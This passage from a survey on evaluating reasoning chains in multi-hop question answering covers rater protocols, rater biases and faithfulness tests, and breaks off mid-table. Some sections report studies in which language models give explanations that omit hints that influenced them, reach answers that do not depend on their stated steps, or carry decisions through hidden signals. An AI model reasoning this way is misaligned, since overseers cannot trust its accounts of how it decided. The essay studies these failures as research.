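Some researchers rate the chains themselves. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), the paper's authors trained over several rounds and then corrected pre-filled labels. Authors know the task well, but the results they hope for can bias their ratings, and a pre-filled label is easy to accept. The authors who rated chains for *Critical or Compliant?* didn't know which experimental condition each chain was for, which reduced the risk that their hopes would bias the ratings.

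*Beyond Output Correctness* (2026), on reasoning about computer code, describes a good training routine. Three experts wrote the guidelines together, labeled every item independently, and measured their agreement before discussing their labels. If a disagreement exposed an ambiguous rule, they rewrote the rule and relabeled the affected items. Measuring before discussion is important because raters who have talked until they agree will show high agreement.

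The table compares the main designs. Kappa is another agreement coefficient, with the same values for perfect and chance agreement as alpha.

| Study | What raters judged | Form of judgment | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Chain and answer together | Score from 1 to 5 | Seven graduate students | Not reported |
| *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* | Answer, then grounding | Yes or no, then three levels | Four graduate students | Kappa 0.76, then 0.71 |
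| Pham and colleagues | Each step | Yes or no, then error category | Four trained graduates | Kappa 0.82, then 0.75 |
| *Critical or Compliant?* | Whole chain | Four yes-or-no questions | The paper's authors | Kappa 0.87 |
| Wang and Shu | Whole explanation | Ranking on three qualities | Three graduate students | Alpha 0.52 to 0.71 |
| Gienapp and colleagues | Whole response | Pairs on seven qualities | 420 crowd workers | Alpha 0.41 |

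The figures come from different materials and coefficients, so they can't be used to rank the designs. The yes-or-no questions have the highest values, but trained people or authors answered them, and training may explain the high values as much as the format does.

### What a paper should report

Two large reviews from 2026 show that the gaps in the 2021 paper are common. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 rating and labeling tasks from 1,603 papers. Researchers reported the raters' expertise for 86.5% of tasks but training for only 18.7%, and they released their guidelines for 34.1%. They documented these tasks less well when evaluating models than when creating datasets. The review recommends that every paper state, among other things, how it recruited, trained and paid its raters, how many people judged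 each item, and how it controlled quality.

In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked 284 papers on long generated texts against 20 criteria. Only about half of the papers included guidelines for the raters or justified the choice of qualities to rate. Very few used a power analysis, which calculates how many items a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. These figures are generous, because Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information at all.

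Fu and colleagues fit the pattern, since they report the number and education of their raters but don't mention guidelines or training. Kunilovskaya and colleagues point out that not reporting a step doesn't prove that the researchers skipped it.

### The 2021 task, rewritten

A better version of the task could keep the same 400 questions, 800 chains and seven students. The students would first practice by labeling other questions independently, then revise any rule that caused confusion. For each of the 400 questions, two students would judge CRERC's chain, two others would judge SRERC's, and the remaining three would compare the two chains for clarity. The roles would rotate between questions.

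The four students judging a single chain would work through three screens and could not go back:

1. **Grounding.** The screen shows the question, all ten paragraphs and the chain. For each triple, the student answers: "Do the paragraphs support this triple as written?" The options are "yes", "no" and "I can't tell what it means". A "yes" requires the number of a supporting sentence.
2. **Completeness.** The student answers: "If every triple were true, what answer would they give to the question?" Students may compare dates or numbers themselves, and write "none" if a step is missing.
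3. **Answer correctness.** The system's answer and the gold answer now appear, and the student says whether they mean the same thing. "Montreuil-sous-Bois" would count as "Montreuil".

The other three students would see the two chains side by side, in random order and without the paragraphs:

4. **Clarity.** "Which chain is easier to follow?" The options are the left chain, the right chain and "no difference".

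One of these three would settle any disagreement on the first three questions, after judging clarity. The researchers would calculate agreement before that happened.

The third option under grounding is for triples such as (Osita Chidoka, younger, 18 July 1971) and the Vanderbilt triple with no relation.

The workload is manageable. Yadav and colleagues needed about four minutes for each difficult response on MuSiQue. At that rate, judging each of the 800 chains twice would take about 107 hours, or 15 hours per student, plus the time to rate clarity. It should take less because most of these chains have only two triples.

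Here is how the task would probably turn out for both Earnhardt chains and for the invented chain with the wrong comparison, provided that the paragraphs support the gold triples:

| Question | SRERC's Earnhardt chain | CRERC's Earnhardt chain | Birth dates, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples supported | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Answer the triples give | Dale Earnhardt, or none | Ralph Earnhardt | Osita Chidoka |
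| System's answer correct | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clarity | Probably no difference | Probably no difference | No second chain to compare |

A student might write "none" for SRERC's chain because "grandfather" doesn't specify the father's side. Either way, the triples don't lead to Ralph, so the second question shows that SRERC's chain conflicts with its answer. The two chains that could both have scored 3 in 2021 now have opposite results for grounding and for the answer.

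The researchers should report the four results separately, since raters could find SRERC's chains clearer than another system's but less well grounded. They should also report each result by type of question. Fu and colleagues guess that phrases from the question make a chain easier to follow, and the fourth question, on clarity, would test this directly.

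## Can raters tell whether a chain is faithful to the model?

In 2021, Fu and colleagues asked their seven students whether the model had faithfully shown its reasoning process. The rewritten task leaves out this question. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that people cannot judge whether a model has shown its reasoning faithfully.

### The argument against asking people

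Their argument has five steps:

1. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its answer.
2. To judge that, a person has to compare the explanation with the model's process.
3. People don't know the process. If they understood the model, they wouldn't need an explanation.
4. Their judgment must therefore rest on something else, namely how convincing they find the explanation.
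5. So human ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness.

Jacovi and Goldberg leave steps 2 and 4 implicit, but the conclusion depends on them.

They object to human gold labels for a similar reason. An explanation of a wrong answer can be faithful too, but a gold label reflects what people think the model should have done. Evidence F1 has the same problem, even though a program took the gold chains from Wikidata. Suppose a system looks up the 7th Earl of Exeter's mother instead of his father, then looks up her father, and answers "Sir John Brownlow". A chain listing those two lookups would be faithful and show a developer what went wrong, but its evidence F1 would be 0.

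Step 3 is the easiest to dispute because it treats understanding a model as all or nothing. Someone might know enough about a model to reject some explanations without knowing everything it does. For *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), experts labeled the written reasoning of four language models as faithful or unfaithful and gave reasons. Their final agreement was high, with kappa between 0.81 and 0.97 depending on the subject area. But agreement shows only that the experts applied the same standard, which could have been a shared idea of good reasoning. To find out whether the labels were right, researchers would have to compare them with measurements on the models.

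The students in 2021 had even less information. They saw a chain and a final answer, and could not tell from these whether the system had followed the chain or composed it afterwards. CRERC and SRERC also build their chains from the same kind of lookups and differ mainly in how they word relations, so SRERC's higher score (4.22 to 4.03) is poor evidence that its chains were more faithful. Fu and colleagues' own explanation is that phrases from the question make the reasoning easier to see, which concerns readability rather than faithfulness.

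### Faithful by construction

The best reply to Jacovi and Goldberg is that raters don't need to establish faithfulness if the system's design guarantees it. Fu and colleagues had this in mind when they criticized systems that use an additional classifier to pick supporting sentences, because nothing shows that its picks are connected to the answer. In their own system, each triple in the chain records what the Reader received and returned, so anyone who reads the code can confirm that the chain is accurate. Raters then need to judge only whether it is clear and grounded.

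According to *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), information in faithful reasoning should flow from the prompt to the answer only through the written reasoning. CRERC and SRERC meet this standard fairly well because, for compositional and inference questions, the Reader receives the sub-questions but never the original question.

Information can still bypass the chain in two ways. The paragraph filter starts from names in the question and selects the paragraphs the Reader receives, but the chain doesn't show which ones. For comparison questions, the Comparator receives the full question with the two values, and the chain usually omits the comparison.

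#### What the Earnhardt chain records

A chain can be faithful in this sense and still be factually wrong. SRERC's chain about Kerry Earnhardt's paternal grandfather wrongly labels Kerry's father, Dale, as his grandfather, but it is faithful as a log because the Relation Extractor did pass "grandfather" to the Reader.

A rater has no way to separate these two facts. Someone who noticed that the chain conflicts with the answer, Ralph Earnhardt, might wrongly conclude that the system had found the answer by some other route, though that inference would be reasonable for most explanations.

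The log is also misleading about the Reader, which found a father each time. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, discuss a similar problem in systems built from named modules, where a module may not do what its name suggests. They distinguish the causal chain behind an output from the behavior people attribute to the system when they see that chain. An explanation can show the causal chain correctly and still lead people to attribute the wrong behavior to the system.

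In the chain for Alice Claypoole Vanderbilt's mother-in-law, the Reader found Alice's husband even though its input named no relation. It may have learned in training that a missing relation usually means "spouse", or it may have picked a prominent name from the paragraphs. The log accurately shows that the relation was empty, but it doesn't show what the Reader used to choose the name.

#### Checking the guarantee

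In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a system's "inherent interpretability" is only a claim until someone verifies it. Their example is attention, which lets a network give different weights to different words. Some researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation, but later studies cast doubt on their faithfulness.

Their *Aligning* paper tests a design that looks safer. A selector highlights words in a text, and a predictor classifies the text using only those words. But the selector could make the decision itself and signal it through the positions of the highlights. To check for such a signal, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another classifier on the positions alone. On a set of news articles, it predicted one system's decisions with a score of 41.4, compared with 25 for guessing. This doesn't prove that the predictor used the signal,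 as they point out, but nothing in the design prevented it.

SRERC's use of "grandfather" to mean "father" resembles a private code of this kind, though it probably arose from how the Reader was trained. Researchers could easily check whether the relation matters by giving the Reader "Kerry Earnhardt" with "mother", with "father" and with no relation. If it returned Dale every time, the relation in the chain would have had little effect on the result. Fu and colleagues report no such test.

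### Removing facts to see what changes

In tests called interventions, researchers change something that the explanation presents as important, run the model again, and see whether its output changes. These tests require neither human opinions nor gold chains.

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020), in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, designed an intervention for systems that answer HotpotQA questions and list sentences as explanations. They had noticed that existing systems sometimes took an answer from a sentence missing from the explanation, and sometimes included sentences in the explanation that were unrelated to the answer.

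Their fact-removal score, FARM, compares two kinds of deletion. Let c_rel(k) be the share of questions for which the answer changes after researchers remove up to k sentences that the system listed as relevant. Let c_irr(k) be the share for which it changes after they remove up to k of the other sentences. Then:

FARM(k) = c_rel(k) / (1 + c_irr(k))

Their answer-location score, LocA, checks whether the answer appears in the explanation. Of A answers in total, let I be the number found inside the listed sentences and O the number found in other sentences:

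LocA = I / (A + O)

Both scores range from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Suppose a system answers ten questions. Deleting one listed sentence from each question changes eight answers, and deleting one unlisted sentence from each changes two, so FARM(1) is 0.8 / (1 + 0.2), or 0.67. If seven of the ten answers appear in listed sentences and three appear elsewhere, LocA is 0.7 / (1 + 0.3), or 0.54.

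Schuff and colleagues deleted the sentences that the system cited, whereas Tao and colleagues deleted steps of the gold chain. FARM therefore also works for wrong answers. In the Brownlow example, deleting the sentence about the 7th Earl's mother should change the answer, and the system would get credit for citing that sentence.

The scores have weaknesses too. If every deletion changes the answer, FARM is 0.5, even though the explanation is no better than a random selection. Neither score would penalize a system that listed every sentence in the ten paragraphs, because no sentence or answer would fall outside the explanation. LocA also involves no intervention, so it doesn't show whether the system used the listed sentence that contains the answer.

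#### A leak in a closed design

Schuff and colleagues compared a baseline with two modified systems. "Select and forget" picks the relevant sentences, then blanks out its internal representations of all the others before answering. The other adds a penalty during training to tie answers more closely to explanations.

Select and forget is designed to answer only from the sentences it lists. But when Schuff and colleagues removed up to four unlisted sentences, 13.9% of its answers changed. This is probably because the system reads all the sentences together before it blanks any out, so the representation of a listed sentence can contain information from an unlisted one. Removing text could also change which sentences it selects. Either way, a reader who trusted the design would have been wrong about the explanations for those answers.

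### What a user study can add

Schuff and colleagues then tested whether their scores predicted how well people could use the explanations. They recruited 40 participants and assigned each to one of four conditions: the baseline system, the select-and-forget system, the system with the added penalty, or the gold answers and explanations. Everyone saw the same 25 HotpotQA questions, with answers and explanations from their assigned condition, and judged whether each answer was correct. They discarded responses that took less than 15 seconds or more than five minutes, along with those from participants who already knew the answer, which removed 12.1% of the data.

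The last two rows of the table show how users' judgments changed relative to the baseline. A false positive is a wrong answer that a user accepts as correct.

| Measure | Baseline | Select and forget | Added penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer F1 | 63.76 | 59.99 | 63.56 |
| Joint F1 | 52.51 | 50.71 | 49.66 |
| FARM(4) | 66.20 | 75.54 | 73.32 |
| LocA | 60.49 | 70.60 | 67.92 |
| Users' correct judgments | | +9.17% | +10.79% |
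| Users' false positives | | −9.25% | −6.43% |

The baseline had the highest answer F1 and joint F1, but its users made the fewest correct judgments and accepted the most wrong answers (false positives). Joint F1 ranked the three systems in the reverse order of users' correct judgments. Users accepted fewer wrong answers from systems with higher FARM(4) and LocA scores. FARM(1) ranked the systems in the same order as users' correct judgments, but FARM(4) and LocA did not.

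These rankings are suggestive at best. Three systems can be ranked in only six ways, so two unrelated rankings have a one in three chance of being identical or exactly reversed. Schuff and colleagues compared many automatic scores with many measures of user behavior, so some matches were bound to occur by chance. The study's evidence that FARM or LocA can predict which explanations will be useful is weaker than its evidence that a higher F1 doesn't guarantee more useful explanations.

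#### Useful explanations can be unfaithful

Jacovi and Goldberg object to treating users' performance as a sign of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking explanations and judge the answers more accurately. But every explanation would be false, because the highlighted text would play no special part in the model's decision.

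FARM would show that this system's explanations are unfaithful, because deleting the highlighted words would change its answers no more often than deleting other words. User performance can therefore be completely unrelated to faithfulness. This objection doesn't affect the main claim by Schuff and colleagues, that their scores are closer to users' experience, but it does mean that the results from their 40 participants aren't evidence that select and forget's explanations are faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* treats usefulness, which it calls utility, as a separate property from plausibility and faithfulness.

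### What drives a language model's answer?

Current language models usually write the chain and the answer in one continuous text, and the question stays in the input throughout. No separate module forces the answer to depend on the chain, so researchers have to test whether it does.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, ran such a test on questions with two to six hops. They used invented names, so the models couldn't know the answers from training, and supplied facts in the form "The r of X is Y". The models had to write each step before giving the final answer. For each step, the researchers prepared an alternative fact that would lead to a different, known answer. They then intervened in two ways:

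- **Text editing:** They replaced the name in the written step with the alternative and let the model continue.
- **Activation patching:** They left the text alone but replaced the model's internal values at that step with values from a run using the alternative fact.

An intervention counted as successful only if the model gave the specific answer that the alternative implied. A merely different answer did not count.

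| Model | Text editing | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.2% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.6% | 54.8% |

In the larger model, about three quarters of the written steps carried information that determined the answer. Patching random positions produced the predicted answer only 11.3% of the time. The larger model's rate stayed between 75% and 79% at every chain length, but the smaller model's fell from 68.4% with two hops to 29.7% with six, so its answer depended less on each step as the chain grew longer.

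Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates faithfulness. But the gap could partly come from patching, because even patching the original fact in the prompt worked only 83% of the time. Both models are also small, and the invented names removed one of the main ways to bypass a chain. A model that remembers the earls of Exeter from training could ignore its written steps more easily.

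Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, tested 12 models on tasks where a fixed rule determines the answer from the intermediate steps. In the fact-checking task, the model answered yes-or-no questions about a claim, and those answers implied a verdict. On average across the models, the model's verdict matched the one implied by its answers for about 70% of claims. The researchers then changed some of the answers and asked for a new verdict. The verdict was consistent with the answers both before and after the change for only about 46% of claims.

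The largest model, Qwen3-235B, dropped from 45% to 10%. Its size may even have made it less dependent on the steps. On average, the models got 82% of verdicts right without writing any intermediate answers, so they had little need for them.

When the models passed their intermediate answers to an external tool that computed the verdict, most of the inconsistency disappeared. This supports the case for pipelines like CRERC, in which code enforces a link that a model doesn't reliably maintain by itself. However, the code guarantees only that link. Even if a tool adds up a checklist correctly, the model may not have filled it in from the evidence.

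#### Leaving something out

Another common test adds a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer without mentioning the hint, its reasoning counts as unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) reports results from this test on three sets of multi-hop questions, where at least 80% of the chains failed.

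Zaman and Srivastava then replaced each failed chain with three dots. In one setting, this changed the answer for 60% of a model's failed chains, although the rate was much lower in others. Where the answer changed, the chain had influenced it even though the chain left out the hint. Zaman and Srivastava therefore distinguish incomplete explanations from unfaithful ones. By that standard, CRERC's chains are incomplete because they don't mention its paragraph filter, but this omission doesn't make the lookups in them false.

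Results like these favor Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, which can vary between tasks and even individual inputs. SRERC's faithfulness seems to vary between inputs. The word "father" accurately described its lookup of Kévin Ledanois's father, but it used "grandfather" inaccurately when it looked up Kerry Earnhardt's father.

### Can readers see what mattered?

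Interventions can also be used to check people's judgments, which directly addresses the dispute over step 3. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked 80 people with university degrees to read the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 wrote for simple math problems. Each of the 50 questions showed one marked sentence and four earlier ones, and participants had to pick the earlier sentence whose removal would make the model write something different in place of the marked one. The researchers had already determined the correct answers by removing each earlier sentence and rerunning the model.

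Participants answered correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Nobody scored above 48%, and neither a technical background nor more time on a question helped. On half the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same option, but that option was right in only 40% of those cases. High agreement, like that in *FaithCoT-Bench*, therefore does not guarantee that people have identified what influenced a model.

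The task was harder than judging a two-step chain. In one example, the marked sentence gives the length of a sprint as 60 meters. An earlier sentence contains the same figure, but removing that sentence made no difference, presumably because the figure was also in the problem. The sentence that influenced the marked one was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Few readers would guess that, and chains of triples don't contain such remarks. The study shows that people can't identify causal influence by reading a long text, but they might do better with a two-step chain such as (7th Earl, father, 6th Earl) followed by (6th Earl, father, 5th Earl).

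In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) compared ratings with a different intervention. They retrained a model to make the content of one step less likely, then asked the question again without any written reasoning. If the probability of the original answer fell, the model had probably relied on that content. Fifteen students familiar with language processing rated how well each of 100 steps supported the answer, on a scale from 1 to 5.

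The correlation between the ratings and the measured effects was only 0.15. It rose to 0.27 when Tutek and colleagues left out steps whose removal had made the original answer more likely. The correlation may be weak partly because only one student rated each step, and the students were asked whether the step supported the answer rather than whether it influenced the model. But Fu and colleagues' students also rated how convincing a chain looked, and these results are no evidence that such ratings reflect what a model used.

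### What is left for raters

Raters can still answer all four questions in the rating protocol above, because none of them depends on the model's internal process.

Raters can also help test faithfulness without judging it themselves. An intervention requires predicting what the model should do if the explanation is accurate. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane could calculate that prediction because they had invented all the facts, but when a chain is in ordinary words, someone has to interpret them. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a related method, forward simulation, in which people predict the model's decision from the input and the explanation, without seeing the model.

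For SRERC, raters could receive the paragraphs and the first two parts of a triple and fill in the third. The researchers would then compare their answers with the Reader's:

| Input | What raters would probably write | What the Reader returned |
|---|---|---|
| Thayagam, came out | 1996 | 1996 |
| Kerry Earnhardt, grandfather | Ralph Earnhardt | Dale Earnhardt |
| David Faurschou, younger | No clear answer | January 28, 1956 |

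The match for "came out" suggests that the phrase describes the lookup accurately. The mismatch for "grandfather" shows that the label misdescribes what the Reader did, and the blank for "younger" shows that the label gives too little information. A match does not prove that the Reader used the relation, since the Reader might return 1996 for *Thayagam* whatever word it received. To rule that out, researchers would have to change the relation and run the Reader again.

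## What pushes raters' scores away from the chain's quality?

Fu and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why the students scored SRERC higher. Relations copied from the question may be easier to follow, and "the bias of workers" may have affected the result. Both reasons may describe the same effect.

One question asks who is younger, Osita Chidoka or David Faurschou. CRERC gives each man's date of birth, and a rater has to work out that the later date belongs to the younger man. SRERC puts the word "younger" next to the same dates, so a rater can quickly match the chain to the question. If raters mistake easy reading for good reasoning, SRERC's score rises even though the reasoning in its chain is no better.

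When researchers ask raters which chain is clearer, ease of reading is a legitimate reason to prefer one. It is a bias when it raises a score meant to measure something else, such as whether the steps are true.

### Errors that a larger panel removes

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, models each judgment as the true quality plus a lasting bias plus noise that differs every time. Averaging seven scores reduces the noise, such as errors from lapses of attention, and a larger panel reduces it further, but a bias that every rater shares stays in the average.

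Many biases fall between these extremes, because people with similar training partly share them. Let σ² be the variance of the raters' biases around the common one, ρ the correlation between any two raters in this respect, and k the number of raters. The variance left in the average is then:

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / k]

If each rater's bias has variance σ² and the biases of any two raters have correlation ρ, the variance of the average bias never falls below σ²ρ, however many raters take part. A panel of k raters reduces bias only as much as k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent raters would. Seven students would be equivalent to 1.75 independent students at a correlation of 0.5, and to only 1.1 at 0.9. Their noise would still average out, so the panel would look precise while staying almost as biased as one student.

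A bias that raters share can distort a comparison if it favors one system. If every student instead added half a point to every chain, SRERC would still lead by 0.19. Fu and colleagues did not publish the individual scores, so we can only use the printed chains and the systems' results to infer which way a bias moved their comparison.

### A right answer

Right answers usually come from sound chains, so a right answer gives a rater some reason to think the steps are good. But a rater who judges the steps by the answer is no longer checking the steps themselves.

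*Critical or Compliant?* measured the effect with 800 crowd workers. Each saw a picture with a short scenario, a model's step-by-step reasoning, and its verdict on whether the behavior was morally acceptable. The researchers left some chains intact and planted one error in each of the others. They also varied whether the verdict matched the benchmark's label. The table shows how many workers said the reasoning contained an error.

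| Chain | Verdict matches the label | Verdict contradicts the label |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

Workers reported more errors in every kind of chain when the verdict was wrong, including chains that had no errors. They objected more readily but still told contradictory chains from intact ones about equally well. The gap between the two was 51 points with a right verdict and 55 with a wrong one.

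Workers could reasonably disagree with the labels on these moral questions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a correct answer from the effect of an answer the workers agree with.

Psychologists call it halo error when one strong impression affects how a rater judges qualities that should be judged separately. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found this error by including responses that a model had written for a different request. Crowd workers correctly marked these responses as irrelevant. They also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither quality depended on the request.

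The rewritten rating task guards against both effects by hiding the answer at first and asking about each quality separately. Separate questions seem to help. When Gienapp and colleagues asked crowd workers about seven qualities of a response, the correlations between ratings of different qualities ranged from 0.18 to 0.57, so the workers at least partly distinguished the qualities.

In the 2021 comparison, CRERC probably had slightly more right answers, since it led on the development set by less than two points. Even if a right answer added a full point to a chain's score, this difference would give CRERC an advantage of only about 0.02. A larger effect probably favored SRERC. Raters overlook faults in a chain when its answer is right, and SRERC's chains had more faults to overlook, such as the false family tree that ends at Kerry Earnhardt's real grandfather.

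### What the rater already believes

People also accept bad arguments when the conclusion seems true, which psychologists call belief bias. *Memory, reasoning, and categorization* gives the example of an argument that nothing addictive is cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because both premises could hold even if every addictive thing were a cigarette. People often accept this argument but usually reject one of the same form that concludes that some cigarettes are not addictive.

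The effect can be large. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* cites an experiment by Evans and co-workers in which people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. Psychologists disagree about the mechanism. On one account described in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, people accept believable conclusions and reason carefully only about unbelievable ones. On another, belief matters only once people have found that a conclusion is consistent with the premises but does not follow from them.

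The moral reasoning experiment shows a similar pattern. Among workers who saw a flawed chain, those who missed the error rated their agreement with the verdict at 4.08 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.30 for those who caught it. Agreement may have made workers careless, but catching the error could also have lowered their agreement.

Researchers can ask raters what they knew beforehand. In *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents* (2017), three crowd workers judged whether a fact followed from a chain of documents and said whether they had already known it. They already knew the fact in only 4.6% of cases. But this check doesn't detect when a fact merely seems plausible to a rater. A worker who had never heard of the footballer Witold Cichy could still guess from his name that he was Polish, and so accept a weak chain.

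Prior beliefs probably had little effect on the comparison of SRERC and CRERC, because the two systems usually named the same people and gave the same answers. Each student's knowledge would also vary, so its effect on the scores would tend to average out, unlike the effect of a stereotype that all seven held.

### Confident and familiar wording

Readers can mistake a confident tone for knowledge. In the same moral reasoning experiment, the researchers reworded the chains without changing their content, adding words such as "might" to some and "definitely" to others. With hedged wording, 50.4% of workers reported an error, compared with 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. These averages appear to include the intact chains, so some of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms. However, the effect was clearest for missing steps, which were real errors.

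Hosking and colleagues found a similar effect when they used hidden instructions to make models write assertively or cautiously. They compared crowd workers' judgments with their own careful checks of 300 examples for each type of error. The crowd workers missed more factual errors, and the gap was larger for assertive text.

A bare triple has no room for "definitely", so these results apply to SRERC only by analogy. Its advantage would come from repeating the question, which neither experiment varied. Researchers could test this directly by preparing three versions of the same chain:

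| Version | Triple for the film *Thayagam* |
|---|---|
| Knowledge base label | (Thayagam, publication date, 1996) |
| Words from the question | (Thayagam, came out, 1996) |
| Other ordinary words | (Thayagam, was released in, 1996) |

Each rater would see only one version and say whether the paragraphs support it. All three versions are true, so any difference in the answers would be a bias. If raters judged the second and third versions supported equally often, they would be responding to ordinary English rather than to wording repeated from the question.

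This bias is the most likely to have helped SRERC. Every student read the same questions and saw the same echoes, so adding more students would not have removed the effect. Fluency could have lowered SRERC's scores, though, because some of its triples were clumsy or incomplete.

### Longer explanations

A long explanation looks like the product of more work or more knowledge. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 179 people to read a model's explanation and estimate the chance that its answer was correct. The explanations came in long and short versions, which for GPT-3.5, for example, had medians of 115 and 34 words. A third version gave no reasons, only a statement of the model's confidence.

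Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability as the probability that a person rated a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing gives 0.5. The probability was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

The models in that study are old, but *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. Its 28 participants predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing the model's explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

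Researchers can compare chains with the same number of triples to limit the effect of length, or check whether scores rise with length. The effect was probably small for SRERC and CRERC. In the eight printed cases, their chains differ in length only where SRERC adds a triple comparing two dates, which a rater could fairly reward. Some raters may also prefer shorter chains, which would partly offset a preference for longer ones among others on the same panel.

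### Order and suggestions

A rater may score a chain by comparing it with the one just before it. An annotator who scored the subjectivity of texts for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that, after several very subjective texts in a row, they tended to score the next ones lower than they otherwise would have.

That is one person's impression, and Gienapp and colleagues found no such effect when they tested for it. They had crowd workers judge 377 pairs of responses in both left-right orders. If workers had favored one side, they would have agreed more within each order than across the two combined, but agreement was nearly the same. Agreement also barely changed between the first and second halves of each questionnaire. However, the workers agreed so little overall that this test could easily have missed a small effect.

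Suggestions have a stronger influence on raters. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowd workers labeled the themes in quotes from community conversations, some alone and others with labels suggested by a language model. The suggestions did not save time, but they made workers more confident and significantly changed which labels they chose. Language models also scored significantly higher when graded against the labels from workers who saw suggestions. This is a case of anchoring, in which people stay close to the first plausible option they see.

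The safest way to collect chain ratings is to show no suggested scores and give each rater the chains in a different random order. Order can still affect each rater's scores, but the effects differ between raters and so average out instead of influencing everyone the same way.

The students in 2021 may have seen CRERC's chain first, as in the paper's appendix. If so, they had already read "date of birth" when they reached SRERC's "younger" beside the same date. That order would have made the odd label easier to understand, which would have helped SRERC.

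### Uneven use of the scale

One student may give 3 to a chain that another would give 4. This has little effect on the comparison between systems if both students score both. For example, if the strict student gives CRERC 3 and SRERC 4, and the lenient one gives them 4 and 5, both put SRERC one point ahead. But if the strict student scores only CRERC and the lenient one only SRERC, SRERC's lead grows to two points.

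Many-facet Rasch models correct for such differences statistically. *Rating the Raters* (2026) explains how they place raters and the material they judge on a common scale. With one question per chain, the model is:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = q − α − τ_k

Here P_k is the probability of a score of k, q is the chain's quality, α is the rater's severity, and τ_k is how hard it is to move from a score of k − 1 to k. Once the model has estimated α, a 3 from a strict rater can indicate the same quality as a 4 from a lenient one.

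Such models usually assume that a rater is equally severe with everything. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) questions this, because raters may be harsher on some subjects than on others. Extended models can estimate how one rater's severity changes relative to the rest of the panel. But if all seven students favored SRERC's wording by the same amount, that bias would look the same in the scores as better chains.

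In 2021 all seven students apparently scored both systems, so differences in how strictly they scored should have canceled out. A more likely problem is that scores bunched near the top of the scale. Both averages were above 4 out of 5, and a student who gave nearly everything a 5 could hardly show a preference. That would have narrowed the gap between the systems, whichever was better. Labeling every point on the scale, or having raters compare chains in pairs, would reduce the problem.

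### Knowing which system wrote the chain

Raters may also judge the source instead of the text. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) tested this with literary passages by a person and by GPT-4, shown without labels, with the correct labels or with the labels swapped. Across 2,780 responses, swapping the labels shifted people's choices by 13.7 percentage points toward the text labeled as human. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), raters couldn't tell which of two unlabeled texts a person had written, but they preferred whichever text was labeled "Human Generated", even when the label was false.

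Medical researchers try to avoid the same problem by not telling the people who assess patients which treatment each patient received. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* cites reviews in which assessors who knew the treatment exaggerated its effects by 27% to 68%. A broader review, *The impact of blinding on trial results*, also found exaggeration but rated most of the evidence low-certainty.

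A chain's wording can reveal which system wrote it even when the name is hidden, so researchers can ask raters at the end to guess the system behind each chain. If the guesses are much better than chance, hiding the names did not conceal the systems' identities.

The direction of this bias in 2021 is hard to infer. Students who knew the project might have favored CRERC for its record scores or SRERC for its greater versatility. Fu and colleagues call SRERC's win surprising, which suggests that they at least had not expected it.

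### Lack of skill

Not every wrong score comes from a bias. Su, Cardie and Healey (2025), in *Multi-Hop Question Answering*, tested 40 crowd workers on 2WikiMultiHopQA and excluded one whose answers made no sense. The workers did five tasks in a fixed order:

| Task | Accuracy | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a multi-hop question from the paragraphs | 80.2% | 97.2 seconds |
| Split a multi-hop question into simple ones | 78.2% | 20.2 seconds |
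| Answer a simple question from the paragraphs | 84.1% | 138.8 seconds |
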